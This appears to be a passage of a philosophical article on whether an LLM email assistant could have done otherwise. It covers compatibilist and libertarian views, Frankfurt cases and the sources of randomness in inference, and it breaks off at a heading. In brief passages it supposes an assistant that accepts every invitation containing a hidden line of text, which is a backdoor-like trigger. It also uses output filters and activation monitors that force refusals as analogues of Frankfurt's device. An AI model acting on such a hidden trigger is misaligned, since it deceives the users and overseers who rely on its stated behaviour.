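In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), Dennett argues that people can have the kinds of control worth wanting, and that creating oneself from nothing isn't worth wanting. In later work that Gogoshin summarises, he says that societies hold people responsible without examining too closely how far they made themselves, because this leads to more responsible behaviour. The threat of punishment deters people who are roughly rational, and those who behave well get the benefits of belonging to what he calls the "moral agents club".

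Skeptics can accept deterrence as a forward-looking aim, though Pereboom and Caruso have moral objections to using punishment for it. Waller doubts that holding people responsible works as well as Dennett thinks, since blaming them for things they can't control often makes them helpless or apathetic. Dennett's justification is even weaker for the email assistant, because it has no membership to lose, as far as anyone can tell, and its developers can change its behaviour without threatening it.

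List replies that the human sciences presuppose choice, and he takes their success as evidence that people do choose. This is a strong reply to the claim that choice is an illusion. But an economist can explain why a man robbed a shop without saying whether he deserves to suffer for it. People and AI systems could therefore have free will in List's sense without basic desert.

### Responsibility for robots without desert

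Gogoshin, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argued in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) that some robots could be morally responsible without deserving praise or blame. In her view, praise and blame mainly train behaviour, since people can't observe each other's motives. Suppose someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, but that reason is the unpleasantness of being resented, not what made breaking the promise wrong. She concludes that any agent that can reliably follow moral rules, including a robot, is morally responsible.

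On this view, adults who constantly break moral rules lack the capacity, so they aren't responsible, while a dependable robot is. Gogoshin accepts this odd consequence. She also infers what responsibility is from what people can observe, and someone could reply that motives matter even when they are hard to detect.

She admits that blaming a robot would leave a "blame vacuum", because a robot can't feel guilty and nobody can meaningfully forgive it. She proposes setting up institutions to make amends on behalf of wrongdoers who can't do so themselves, a group that includes many people. By 2024 she was assuming that AI systems can't be responsible in the basic-desert sense, or as targets of praise and blame. She proposed that the people a system affects should decide beforehand whether to allow its use, knowing how often and in what ways it fails. In the email case, this would mean asking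 the client before the assistant read her messages.

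## Whether an AI system could have done otherwise

People who blame someone usually assume that they could have done something else. Greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely token, makes that assumption hard to apply to a machine. Suppose an email assistant that uses greedy decoding accepts a client's Thursday meeting, and its user, who has lost an afternoon of writing, complains that it could have declined. If an engineer reruns the program with the same weights, prompt and machine state, it will accept every time.

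The complaint that the program "could have declined" is false if it means that the program might have declined in exactly the same state. Incompatibilists usually mean something like this, and they would also say that a person in a deterministic world couldn't have done otherwise. Compatibilists who think that free will requires alternative possibilities need another meaning that allows the complaint to be true. That meaning must also allow such complaints to be false, because some agents can't do otherwise.

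### If it had chosen to decline

The philosophers G. E. Moore (in 1912) and A. J. Ayer (in 1954) defended the conditional analysis, on which an agent could have done otherwise if it would have done otherwise had it chosen or tried to. This claim is compatible with determinism because it concerns a situation that never arose.

The analysis separates some cases correctly. The assistant passes because the loop would have sent a refusal if the assistant had output "decline". An assistant whose account has no permission to send refusals fails, because it would get only an error message each time it output "decline".

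The standard counterexample to the conditional analysis is an agent that can't choose otherwise. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2012) describes someone whose deep obsession makes him incapable of even trying to do anything but one thing, though he might succeed if he tried. Developers could easily build a similar assistant by training it on examples of accepting until no prompt makes "decline" the most likely token. It still has permission to send refusals, so the conditional analysis implies that it could have declined, which looks wrong. Requiring that the agent also have been able to *choose* to decline doesn't solve the problem, because "able to choose" then needs an analysis, and another conditional would face the same counterexample.

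List also borrows an argument from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose that the assistant didn't try to decline, and that it can't decline unless it tries. It follows that it couldn't decline, but not that it would have failed if it had tried. So "it could have declined" and "it would have declined if it had tried" don't mean the same thing.

Some recent compatibilists appeal to general dispositions instead. List objects with the example of a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general disposition, but she can do little to play better that day. Similarly, an AI assistant may decline many invitations yet accept every one that contains a certain hidden line of text.

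In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, List used his choice of coffee that morning to explain what he thinks all this leaves out. He wanted to be able to say that tea was also open to him at the moment of choice. He thought that saying he would have had tea if the world had been a little different was too weak, since many things would then have been different.

### Nearby cases

The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and being sure that he could have holed it. He insisted that he meant in "conditions as they precisely were". Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, think that this phrase is misleading. They point to Austin's next remark, that further experiments might confirm his belief. No later putt would take place under precisely the same conditions, so later putts are relevant only if his claim also covers similar conditions.

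In their account, a statement is possibly true if it holds in at least one world in a set X, and which worlds belong in X depends on what the speaker means. If X is too wide, it includes worlds in which a hopeless golfer took years of lessons, so even he could have holed the putt. The incompatibilist makes X too narrow by including only worlds that match the actual one exactly up to the putt.

Taylor and Dennett discuss chess programs that use pseudorandom numbers. These programs play varied games, but Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes the pair's remark that the same series of games "would spin out" again after a restart. A program's play in similar positions shows whether it could have found a better move in a game it lost, whereas replaying that game does not.

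This approach suits a greedily decoded model. Engineers could test the assistant on 100 versions of the invitation, changing the sender's name, the time of day and the wording. If it declines 30 of them, it could have declined the actual one. The assistant trained only to accept declines none, so it could not have declined. Broad possibility therefore gives the right answer in the case where the conditional analysis fails.

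The weak point is the choice of X, the set of cases that count as nearby. Suppose all 30 refusals went to strangers, but the actual sender was an important client. Or suppose the assistant would have declined if its prompt had told it to protect Thursdays. It's unclear whether X should include either kind of case. Taylor and Dennett accept some vagueness as part of this kind of thinking, while List finds their approach somewhat ad hoc.

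A reader of *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, raised a more basic objection, that saying the golfer could have holed the putt in other conditions is like saying he could have holed it if the grass had been at a different angle. The blogger replied that Taylor and Dennett care about what determinism means for moral and practical life, where an agent's powers across similar situations matter most. He also argued that the luck objection applies to the narrow reading. If two futures could follow from exactly the same conditions, the agent's personality and thinking are the same in both, so they can't explain which one happens.

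The reply is enough for someone deciding whether to keep using the assistant, who needs to know whether it ever turns down clients. It doesn't help someone who thinks the assistant deserves blame only if it could have declined at the moment it accepted.

Taylor and Dennett also address the worry that nobody causes anything in a deterministic world. In such a world, the state of the universe just after the big bang was enough to bring about President Kennedy's assassination, but it wasn't necessary, because a slightly different early universe could also have led to it. When people ask why something happened or who is responsible, they mostly want to know what made the difference. This seems right about causes, and it means that the assistant's goals can make a difference to what it does even if the early universe determined everything. It doesn't show that the assistant had alternatives. Taylor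 and Dennett claim separately that the Consequence Argument relies on an invalid rule of inference, but Gustafsson (2020) argues in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* that their refutation fails against a more standard version.

### What beliefs and goals leave open

List wants a stricter rule for deciding which possibilities count, and he thinks the incompatibilist's argument leaves room for one. Determinism implies that only one future is *physically* possible. Incompatibilists need a further assumption to conclude from this that only one action is possible *for the agent*, and List rejects that assumption. Physical possibility depends on the complete physical state of the world, but he thinks that what an agent can do depends on its agential state, which includes only its beliefs, its goals and its large-scale surroundings. Many physical states can realise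 the same agential state.

Suppose the assistant uses greedy decoding and has only four possible complete states when the invitation arrives: *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Each of these micro-states has exactly one successor. States *a* and *b* differ only in whether the client's message ends with an exclamation mark. In both, the assistant wants to protect Thursdays and to please the client, so both belong to the macro-state "torn". In *c* and *d* it wants only to protect Thursdays, so they belong to the macro-state "firm".

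| Micro-state at time 1 | Macro-state at time 1 | Micro-state at time 2 | Macro-state at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | torn | e | accepted |
| b | torn | f | declined |
| c | firm | g | declined |
| d | firm | h | declined |

List's conclusion follows in four steps:

1. The possible micro-histories are (a, e), (b, f), (c, g) and (d, h). No two of them agree at time 1 and differ at time 2, so the system is deterministic at the micro-level.
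2. Replacing each micro-state with its macro-state gives three different macro-histories: (torn, accepted), (torn, declined) and (firm, declined).
3. The histories (torn, accepted) and (torn, declined) agree at time 1 and differ at time 2, so the system is indeterministic at the macro-level.
4. An action is possible for the agent at a given time if the agent does it in some macro-history that matches the actual one up to that time. If the actual micro-history is (a, e), the assistant was torn and accepted. It was also possible for it to decline, because (torn, declined) matches the actual macro-history at time 1.

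The derivation is valid and adds no randomness, but almost any deterministic system will branch if it is described coarsely enough. The branching also disappears if the macro-state includes the exact text of the prompt, since *a* and *b* are then different macro-states.

List therefore needs a reason to group states by beliefs and goals. He argues that the best guide to what exists in any domain is the best science of that domain. For human action, he thinks this is some advanced form of decision theory, which assumes that agents have more than one option. Adding or removing an option that nobody chooses can change what the theory predicts. A café that adds an overpriced large coffee, for example, may sell more medium ones, which is hard to explain unless customers could have chosen the large one.

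### Whether the openness is only ignorance

A critic can say that the assistant only *seems* to have had two options, because the description leaves out the exclamation mark. Carroll similarly suggested that even if physics is deterministic, people flipping a coin don't know how it will land, so at their level they should treat the outcome as open. List accepted most of this but not the emphasis on knowledge. He replied that solid surfaces, universities and unemployment don't appear in particle physics either, and nobody thinks they exist only because people lack information about particles. He thinks that if beliefs and goals are real, the options that go with them are real too.

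This reply shows that macro-states are real, which the critic can accept. Unemployment would still exist if an economist knew where every particle was, but the assistant's answer is no longer open once an engineer has read the whole prompt. List can respond only that an engineer who uses this information is now asking what the hardware will do, not what the agent can do.

List cites the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", which gives him some support. Kratzer holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" something that the context supplies. People can't fly in view of their bodies, but they can fly to Paris in view of the available transport. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise doesn't mean in view of every fact about the crime, because the answer would then always be no. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" similarly ignores the agent's own program.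 This explains why people are right to say that the assistant could have declined. A skeptic will accept that statement but deny that it supports blame.

The incompatibilist can also ask whether it was up to the assistant to be in state *a* or *b*. The client typed the exclamation mark, and the assistant's beliefs and goals are the same either way. So something the assistant neither noticed nor cared about determined which of its two options it took. List answers that several actions may be possible for an agent even though its beliefs and goals make only one of them rational, and that the agent endorses its action when it takes that one.

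That answer works best when nearly all the micro-states in a group lead to the action that the goals support. If 98 in 100 ways of wording the invitation lead to refusal and two to acceptance, the assistant could have accepted, and its goals still explain the refusal well. If the split is even, the alternatives are real in List's sense, but the goals explain little. If all 100 lead to refusal, the macro-state has only one successor, and on the toy model the assistant couldn't have accepted. List admits that determinism at the psychological level would undermine free will, but in John Horgan's *Free Will Is Real* he says there is currently no support for it in people. Engineers can test a language model far more thoroughly, and some of its choices may turn out to be almost fixed.

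List's two arguments may then lead to different conclusions about a completely reliable assistant. In decision theory, accepting would still be one of its options, because an agent's options include those it rationally rejects. But no micro-state would lead to the assistant accepting. In his paper on AI, List relies on the explanatory argument, which more readily implies that the assistant could have done otherwise.

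Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, argues that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the agential level. He bases this on a simple probabilistic model whose assumptions, he says, List's approach requires. The toy system is consistent as it stands, so an argument like this has to rely on List's further commitments, such as his views on how the levels are related.

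The table shows what each of the three analyses implies about whether the greedily decoded assistant could have declined. Someone who thinks "could have done otherwise" requires that a different action was possible in exactly the same state would answer "no" in every row.

| Case | Conditional analysis | Broad possibility | Agential possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no permission to send refusals | No | No | No |
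| Training has removed every refusal | Yes | No | No |
| It would have declined only with a different goal | Yes | Unclear | No |
| It would have declined a slightly reworded invitation, with the same beliefs and goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A filter that never acts

In his 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt argued that moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In a common version of his example, Jones is deciding whether to shoot Smith. Black, a neuroscientist who wants Smith dead, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding not to shoot, the device will make him decide to shoot. Jones shoots for his own reasons, and the device never intervenes. He couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems fully responsible for it. Frankfurt's explanation was that something can make an action unavoidable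 without helping to bring it about.

Many AI products contain something like Black's device. Suppose the email assistant's developers add an output filter that replaces any reply revealing private information with a refusal. A stranger asks for a client's home address. The model writes a refusal by itself, and the filter passes it on unchanged. The stranger would have got a refusal even if the model had written out the address, but the model still seems to deserve credit for this one.

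The likeness to Frankfurt's case is imperfect because an output filter checks a reply only after the model has written it. The filter did not stop the model from writing out the full address, and doing so would have been a complete choice, even though the filter would then have prevented the bad outcome. The filter therefore removes alternative results but not alternative choices. List suggests separating cases where an agent's own state prevents it from doing otherwise from cases where its surroundings do, and here only the surroundings do. Someone could treat the filter as part of the agent, but then it is no longer an outside intervener like Black and is more like a person's habit of rereading emails before sending them.

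Frankfurt's critics say that his example also leaves Jones an alternative, since he could at least have shown the sign that triggers the device. John Martin Fischer called this a "flicker of freedom" and argued that it is too slight to matter. If the sign is an involuntary twitch, it's hard to see how the possibility of twitching could make Jones responsible for a killing. Fischer's answer doesn't work for the output filter, because writing out someone's address is a much more substantial alternative than a twitch.

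In a better AI version, a monitor reads the model's internal activity during the forward pass, before any token comes out. If the monitor detects that the model is heading towards revealing the address, it alters the activity so that the model refuses. The model then can't even begin the harmful reply, and the only remaining alternative is a different pattern of numbers inside the network, which is a flicker in Fischer's sense.

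### How the monitor knows

Robert Kane in 1985 and David Widerker in 1995 raised a harder problem for Frankfurt, known as the dilemma defence. Black's device relies on a sign that comes before the decision, and the sign either guarantees the decision or doesn't. If it does, earlier events determine what Jones decides, and the example begs the question against incompatibilists, who won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided differently after giving the sign, so he had an alternative.

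Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* concludes that Frankfurt's controllers don't exist, because no information about an undetermined choice exists until someone makes it. A controller would have to intervene beforehand, and would then be responsible for the choice.

Such a controller is easy to build for a greedily decoded model. It can run an exact copy of the model on the same prompt and step in only if the copy's reply is harmful. Apart from stray hardware effects, the prediction is certain, because the model's weights and prompt determine its reply. Incompatibilists think this kind of determination rules out freedom and responsibility, so they will say the model lacked both before anyone installed the controller. Ordinary sampling doesn't change this, because a controller that has the random seed can compute the draws too.

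If the random numbers come from physical noise, the monitor can compute only probabilities. It might find, for example, that the model will refuse with probability 0.7 and reveal the address with probability 0.3. If the monitor waits until after the draw, the model may already have made the harmful choice, but if it steps in before the draw, it intervenes in every case, including those where the model would have refused anyway.

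Alfred Mele, David Robb and other defenders of Frankfurt have designed cases in which the backup needs no warning sign that the agent is about to choose differently. A program can imitate one of these cases with a mask, a rule that makes every random number produce a refusal. Suppose that without the mask, any number below 0.7 produces a refusal, and the number drawn is 0.40. The model would have refused anyway. The mask has ruled out the alternative without predicting anything, and it seems to have made no difference to what happened. Incompatibilists can reply that the mask made the refusal certain before the draw, so the case reintroduces determinism.

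None of the AI versions escapes the dilemma in a way that should convince an incompatibilist, but they do help show where the two sides disagree. Frankfurt's supporters judge the refusal by the process that actually produced it, which an engineer can check by switching off the filter and rerunning the greedily decoded model. If the model still refuses, the filter played no part in the refusal. Incompatibilists think how the process came about also matters, and that no such rerun can show that the process was free.

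### Refusals that follow from settled values

Dennett and List both count Luther's refusal to recant as free, though they disagree about whether he could have recanted. A model that reliably refuses to give out clients' addresses might be free in the same way.

But a completely reliable refusal could also be a compulsion. Luther said he would not recant unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him, which someone with an obsession can't truthfully say. The equivalent test for the assistant is reasons-responsiveness. If it refuses a stranger who begs, flatters or claims to be in a hurry, but gives the client's address to the ambulance crew she has called, it behaves like Luther. If it also refuses the ambulance crew, it is more like List's obsessed agent, even if it explains each refusal well in terms of privacy.

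On Dennett's view, the assistant that makes an exception for the ambulance crew can have free will even if it couldn't have given the stranger the address, whereas List thinks free will requires that ability. If testers try every wording they can think of and the stranger never gets the address, they will have strong evidence that the assistant's values control what it does, and some evidence that, given those values, it couldn't have done otherwise.

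## Where the randomness in AI systems comes from

The same LLM agent can give different replies to the same invitation. The difference can follow from facts that nobody checked, such as the starting number of a random number generator or how busy a server was, or it can come from physical noise, which may not follow from anything earlier. The source matters to libertarians about free will because they require that more than one reply really was possible.

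### Pseudorandom numbers

A pseudorandom generator starts from a seed and repeats the same arithmetic. A small one might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. Then 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1. The sequence continues 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, then returns to 7 and repeats. It looks irregular, but anyone who knows the rule and one of the numbers can work out all the others.

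Dividing by 16 turns each number into one between 0 and 1, which is what the sampler needs. For the meeting invitation at T = 1, the cut-offs are again 0.67 and 0.91, so different seeds give different replies:

| Seed | Arithmetic | Number | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38, remainder 6 | 0.375 | accept |
| 8 | 43, remainder 11 | 0.6875 | decline |
| 12 | 63, remainder 15 | 0.9375 | ask |

Of the 16 possible seeds, 11 (69%) give "accept", 4 (25%) give "decline" and 1 (6%) gives "ask", close to the model's probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Over many runs, an agent's replies can therefore roughly match the model's probabilities even though the seed determines each reply.

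Generators in real use have far longer cycles. Cryptographers also design generators whose next number nobody knows how to predict from the earlier ones, but the seed still determines every number.

The seed often comes from the computer's clock or from physical noise that the operating system has collected. If it came from noise, the whole sequence may depend on one undetermined event. But if the program set its seed before the invitation arrived, only one reply was possible by the time the assistant read it.

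### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, yet the same prompt can still produce different text. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Take 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

When a computer calculates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20, it rounds the sum in brackets to 10^20, and the 0.1 disappears. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives this example. The company's researchers also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

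Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that the variation comes from a chip's many cores adding their results in the unpredictable order in which they finish. The usual forward pass contains no step that works this way. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, they got exactly the same answer each time.

One explanation for why an assistant's reply to the same prompt can vary is the load on the server. A server processes several people's requests together, in a batch, because this is faster. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so the model's scores for possible next words can differ slightly.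 The number of people using the service at that moment can therefore affect the assistant's reply.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", with further differences later. After the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of addition didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

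The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first fixed version and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of variation, and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models.

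Small rounding differences can change the output of greedy decoding when two tokens are nearly tied. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model completing a recipe with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. If rounding reverses their order, greedy decoding picks "butter", and the rest of the text may differ. Ordinary sampling is less sensitive. If rounding moves 0.001 of the probability from one token to the other, the same random number selects a different token only about once in a thousand draws.

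Joshi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which a model's accuracy sometimes varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test at temperature zero. From their own 2026 experiments with deliberate sampling, they report that testers who look at a single deterministic answer miss rare but dangerous outputs that many sampled answers reveal. They therefore think developers should aim for a stable distribution of answers rather than identical ones.

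Rounding variation is unpredictable to the user, but it isn't indeterministic in any sense that supports libertarian free will. Joshi and colleagues point out that whether it counts as nondeterminism depends on what counts as the input. The same prompt can produce different outputs, but the output stays the same if everything the server is processing is the same. Something undetermined could still affect when the other requests arrive, but it would be outside the assistant and unrelated to its reasons.

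The order in which a chip adds numbers breaks the assistant's near-tie between "accept" and "decline", so the tie resembles the inner conflict in Kane's theory only a little.

### Whether irrepeatable runs make a system lifelike

Some researchers think this variation matters more than engineers suppose. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, traces it to rounding, to the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware does its work, and to chaos, in which a system's own dynamics make tiny differences grow very quickly. The preprint cites work that found such growth in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

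Karelin and colleagues argue that each run of a large model is irrepeatable, and so in a sense "mortal". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used "mortal computation" for programs so closely tied to one piece of hardware that they can't be copied and die when it does. Critics of AI have said that a program that can't be lost has nothing at stake, and that nothing can mean anything to it. Karelin and colleagues reply that irrepeatable models escape at least part of this criticism. They also think that meaning can't make a difference if everything is determined in advance, and that some of the models' abilities may come from noise.

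Chaos amplifies differences that already exist, and a chaotic system can be completely deterministic, so chaos doesn't supply the indeterminism this argument needs. A process can be unrepeatable in practice and still be determined. Determinism also doesn't stop meaning from making a difference in List's sense, since the assistant's instructions can make the difference to its reply whatever the underlying arithmetic is.

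Karelin and colleagues count randomness only if it is part of what makes the system work, so that removing it would affect the system's behaviour. Their own examples probably fail this test. Thinking Machines Lab removed the rounding variation by fixing the order of addition. It measured the loss of speed but not the quality of the text, though there is little reason to expect 1,000 identical answers about Feynman to be worse than 80 different ones. The result also counts against the preprint's second cause, at least for ordinary forward passes.

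The word "mortal" also fits badly, because Hinton's mortal programs can't be moved to another machine. A particular run of an AI system may never happen again, but anyone can save the weights and the conversation, move them elsewhere and continue from the same point.

### Electrical noise and quantum noise

Many processors contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. Because much of this noise comes from heat jostling electrons, it's often unclear whether it is undetermined or only too complicated to predict. The same uncertainty exists about brains. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has said that nobody knows how much of the random behaviour of neurons comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat.

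Quantum generators have a better claim. A simple design sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror and records whether each one passes through or bounces off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains why most physicists don't think a hidden pattern determines such results. His evidence is a game for two players who can't communicate:

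1. A referee gives each player a random bit, 0 or 1, and each answers with a bit.
2. If both received 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise they win by giving the same answer.
3. If both always answer 0, they win in three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. No strategy that they agree on in advance does better.
4. If they share a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in a special way, and let measurements guide their answers, they can win about 85% of the time.

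Physicists have confirmed correlations of this kind in experiments since the 1980s. If the particles had carried predetermined answers, they would have been following an ordinary strategy agreed in advance, which could not have exceeded 75%. So the results arise only when someone measures the particles, unless the particles influence each other faster than light or some hidden coordination links them to the measuring devices. Engineers can use the same reasoning to certify that a device's output is random.

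The physics doesn't strictly support treating indeterminism as about as well established as evolution, as Aaronson does. Bohmian mechanics, a rival version of quantum theory, is deterministic and makes the same predictions. As Aaronson describes it, the theory puts all the randomness at the beginning of time, much as a pseudorandom generator gets all its randomness from its seed. Its drawback is that distant particles affect each other instantly. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe. Aaronson is right that Bohmian determinism doesn't affect what anyone can predict, but the Consequence Argument is about what the past and the laws of nature fix, not about prediction.

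Suppose an engineer replaces the email assistant's seeded generator with a quantum one. The weights and scores stay the same, so the assistant still accepts the invitation 67% of the time at T = 1, and nobody could tell from its replies that anything had changed. Under greedy decoding the generator would have no effect, because no step uses its numbers. With sampling, there would no longer be a seed, so nobody could compute the draws beforehand, and repeating them would require a record of every number.

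Aaronson argues from a similar swap. He imagines an intelligent robot that takes its random numbers from decaying atomic nuclei, and asks whether replacing the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation would take away its free will. He finds the idea absurd. A libertarian can answer that the robot with the simulation never had free will, and that the robot with the nuclei meets only one of several conditions for it. This answer is consistent, but it means that two robots could behave in exactly the same way while only one of them is even a candidate for free will.

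### Copying and resetting

Aaronson thinks the kind of unpredictability that matters for free will is uncertainty to which nobody can reliably attach probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If a program crashes when its random number generator returns 3456, the programmer can calculate how often that will happen, but she can't if it crashes when a user types 3456, because she doesn't know which numbers users care about. Aaronson considers a system still mechanistic if its behaviour follows known probabilities. This includes an LLM agent with a quantum generator, because the generator's probabilities can be calculated.

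An LLM agent is also easy to copy. Its weights, prompt, memory and seed are ordinary digital data, which anyone with access can read without changing them. An engineer can run a copy of the agent beforehand to see what it will do, or restore yesterday's version if today's goes wrong. If the randomness came from physical noise instead of a seed, she could still run thousands of copies to estimate the probability of each reply.

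Unlike AI systems, brains may be impossible to copy exactly. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics says that no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, because measuring the state reveals only part of it and disturbs the rest. If a person's choices depend on some details at that scale, no technology could scan a brain perfectly. Aaronson suggests that a few of these details might go back to the start of the universe without leaving any trace that a predictor could read. Nobody could then give even accurate probabilities for some human decisions. He calls this the freebit picture and remains sceptical of it himself.

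The argument from the no-cloning theorem has a serious gap, because the brain may not depend on quantum details at all. Aaronson regards whether it does as an open scientific question. He accepts that the brain almost certainly stores and processes information in an ordinary, non-quantum way, though a tiny event in one neuron could sometimes grow into a different decision. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* points out that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions despite the theorem.

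Aaronson tests his own view by imagining a deterministic AI that converses as well as a person and takes its random numbers from the movements of a gerbil in a box. If those movements are unpredictable in the Knightian sense, the AI seems to gain a capacity for freedom from the gerbil and to lose it when someone unplugs the box. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is just part of the AI's surroundings, because the AI runs exactly the same program with any other source of numbers. In a brain, by contrast, the noise and the thinking may be impossible to separate. Karelin and colleagues proposed a similar test, which a language model's sampler also fails because an engineer can change the source of its random numbers in a few lines of code.

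An assistant can be copied, so deleting one copy loses nothing if another exists, whereas a person's death is irreversible. Aaronson thinks this would make killing a person worse than deleting a backed-up digital mind, and he makes no claim about which of them is conscious. He would treat deleting the last copy of a simulated human mind as murder.

Whether being copyable makes a choice less free is less clear. Aaronson asks why anyone would still say a system has free will if an outsider could predict it completely, even if only by giving accurate probabilities. But he also says that a perfect predictor of someone would amount to a second copy of that person. The copy would predict correctly by weighing the same reasons. If the assistant's goals control its refusal, they also control the copy's, so running the copy first doesn't bypass those goals.

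### What depends on the source

For compatibilists, whether an AI system has free will doesn't depend on where its random numbers come from. List's conditions and tests of reasons-responsiveness give the same results for pseudorandom and quantum numbers with the same probabilities. The source makes no difference to hard incompatibilists either. The amount of randomness does matter to compatibilists, since an assistant that accepts and declines requests about equally often, whatever its instructions, isn't controlled by its goals.

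For a libertarian about free will, an undetermined source of randomness is at most a necessary condition for a free choice. A seed chosen before the invitation arrives doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a rounding error that follows from the server's load. A quantum generator that supplies a fresh number at each draw does meet it, provided that quantum events really are undetermined. It doesn't meet the further conditions that Kane and O'Connor set, since it would work the same way if the engineer connected it to a lottery machine.

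## Replaying a choice and resampling a prompt

A quantum generator may leave open whether the email assistant accepts a meeting, but according to the luck objection, nobody controls an open outcome. Peter van Inwagen gave this objection its best-known form in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), with a thought experiment called the rollback argument. An engineer can do something similar with a language model by running the same prompt a thousand times.

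### A thousand replays

Van Inwagen imagines that Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth, and nothing determined that she would. The argument then runs:

1. Just after she speaks, God returns the universe to exactly its state one minute earlier and lets events go forward again.
2. God does this a thousand times. Since nothing determines what Alice does, she sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth.
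3. As the replays go on, the share of truthful ones almost certainly settles near some value, such as a half.
4. Someone who has watched 726 replays will find it very hard to deny that the outcome of the 727th is a matter of chance.
5. The 727th replay starts from the same state as Alice's original choice, so the original choice was a matter of chance too.
6. This is so whether or not God carries out any replays. Any undetermined act is therefore a matter of chance, and Alice didn't tell the truth freely.

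In the passage that Peped quotes, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after one hundred replays, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand. These counts add up to 101 and 1,001, so van Inwagen may have included the original choice. Both results are typical of a fair coin. The number of heads in 1,001 tosses is usually within about 16 of half, and 493 is only 7.5 away. Van Inwagen also mentions a split of 70% truth and 30% lies, which would serve the argument equally well.

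Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, reports Christopher Franklin's objection that the story merely describes libertarianism "in a rather colorful way". Libertarians already believe that Alice could have gone either way from the same state, so watching her do it shouldn't worry them. But the story does draw attention to an apparent gap in Alice's control. According to Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, she has some control because her reasons influence her, but she seems to lack the control to select one option over the other.

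Van Inwagen thinks that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, but he can't see how an undetermined choice could be free.

### Why agent causation doesn't seem to help

O'Connor and other agent-causal libertarians say that Alice herself causes her decision, so it isn't a matter of chance. Van Inwagen replies that her causing it can be replayed too. Speaks (2009) sets out this argument in *van Inwagen’s criticism of agent-causal theories*. Suppose Alice can cause either of two brain events, LIE or TRUTH, and each determines what she then says. In some replays she causes LIE and in others TRUTH, although everything beforehand is the same. If it's random which one she causes in the next replay, it was also random which one she caused the first time, and so was what she said.

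O'Connor replies with an example in which he has a 0.8 probability of deciding to join his students at the pub. He thinks this number predicts how often he would go if similar circumstances came up many times, but that he himself settles what happens on each occasion.

Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, argue that the explanation can't be divided between Alice and the probability in this way. If Alice settles what happens in every replay, she also settles the whole sequence, such as truth, lie, truth. The sequence fixes the proportion of lies, so Alice explains the proportion and the probability explains nothing. They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The four possible sequences are equally likely, and two of them contain one head and one tail, so an even split is twice as likely as two heads. This explains the result only if chance picks the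 sequence, not if somebody settles each toss.

O'Connor could say that an inclination influences each decision without determining it, as a low price influences customers who still decide for themselves. This would explain why he usually goes to the pub, but not so well why the share of times he goes should settle close to 80%. Bernáth and Tőzsér think only chance can explain that. They conclude that libertarians who want control without chance should deny that free choices have probabilities.

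### Resampling the invitation

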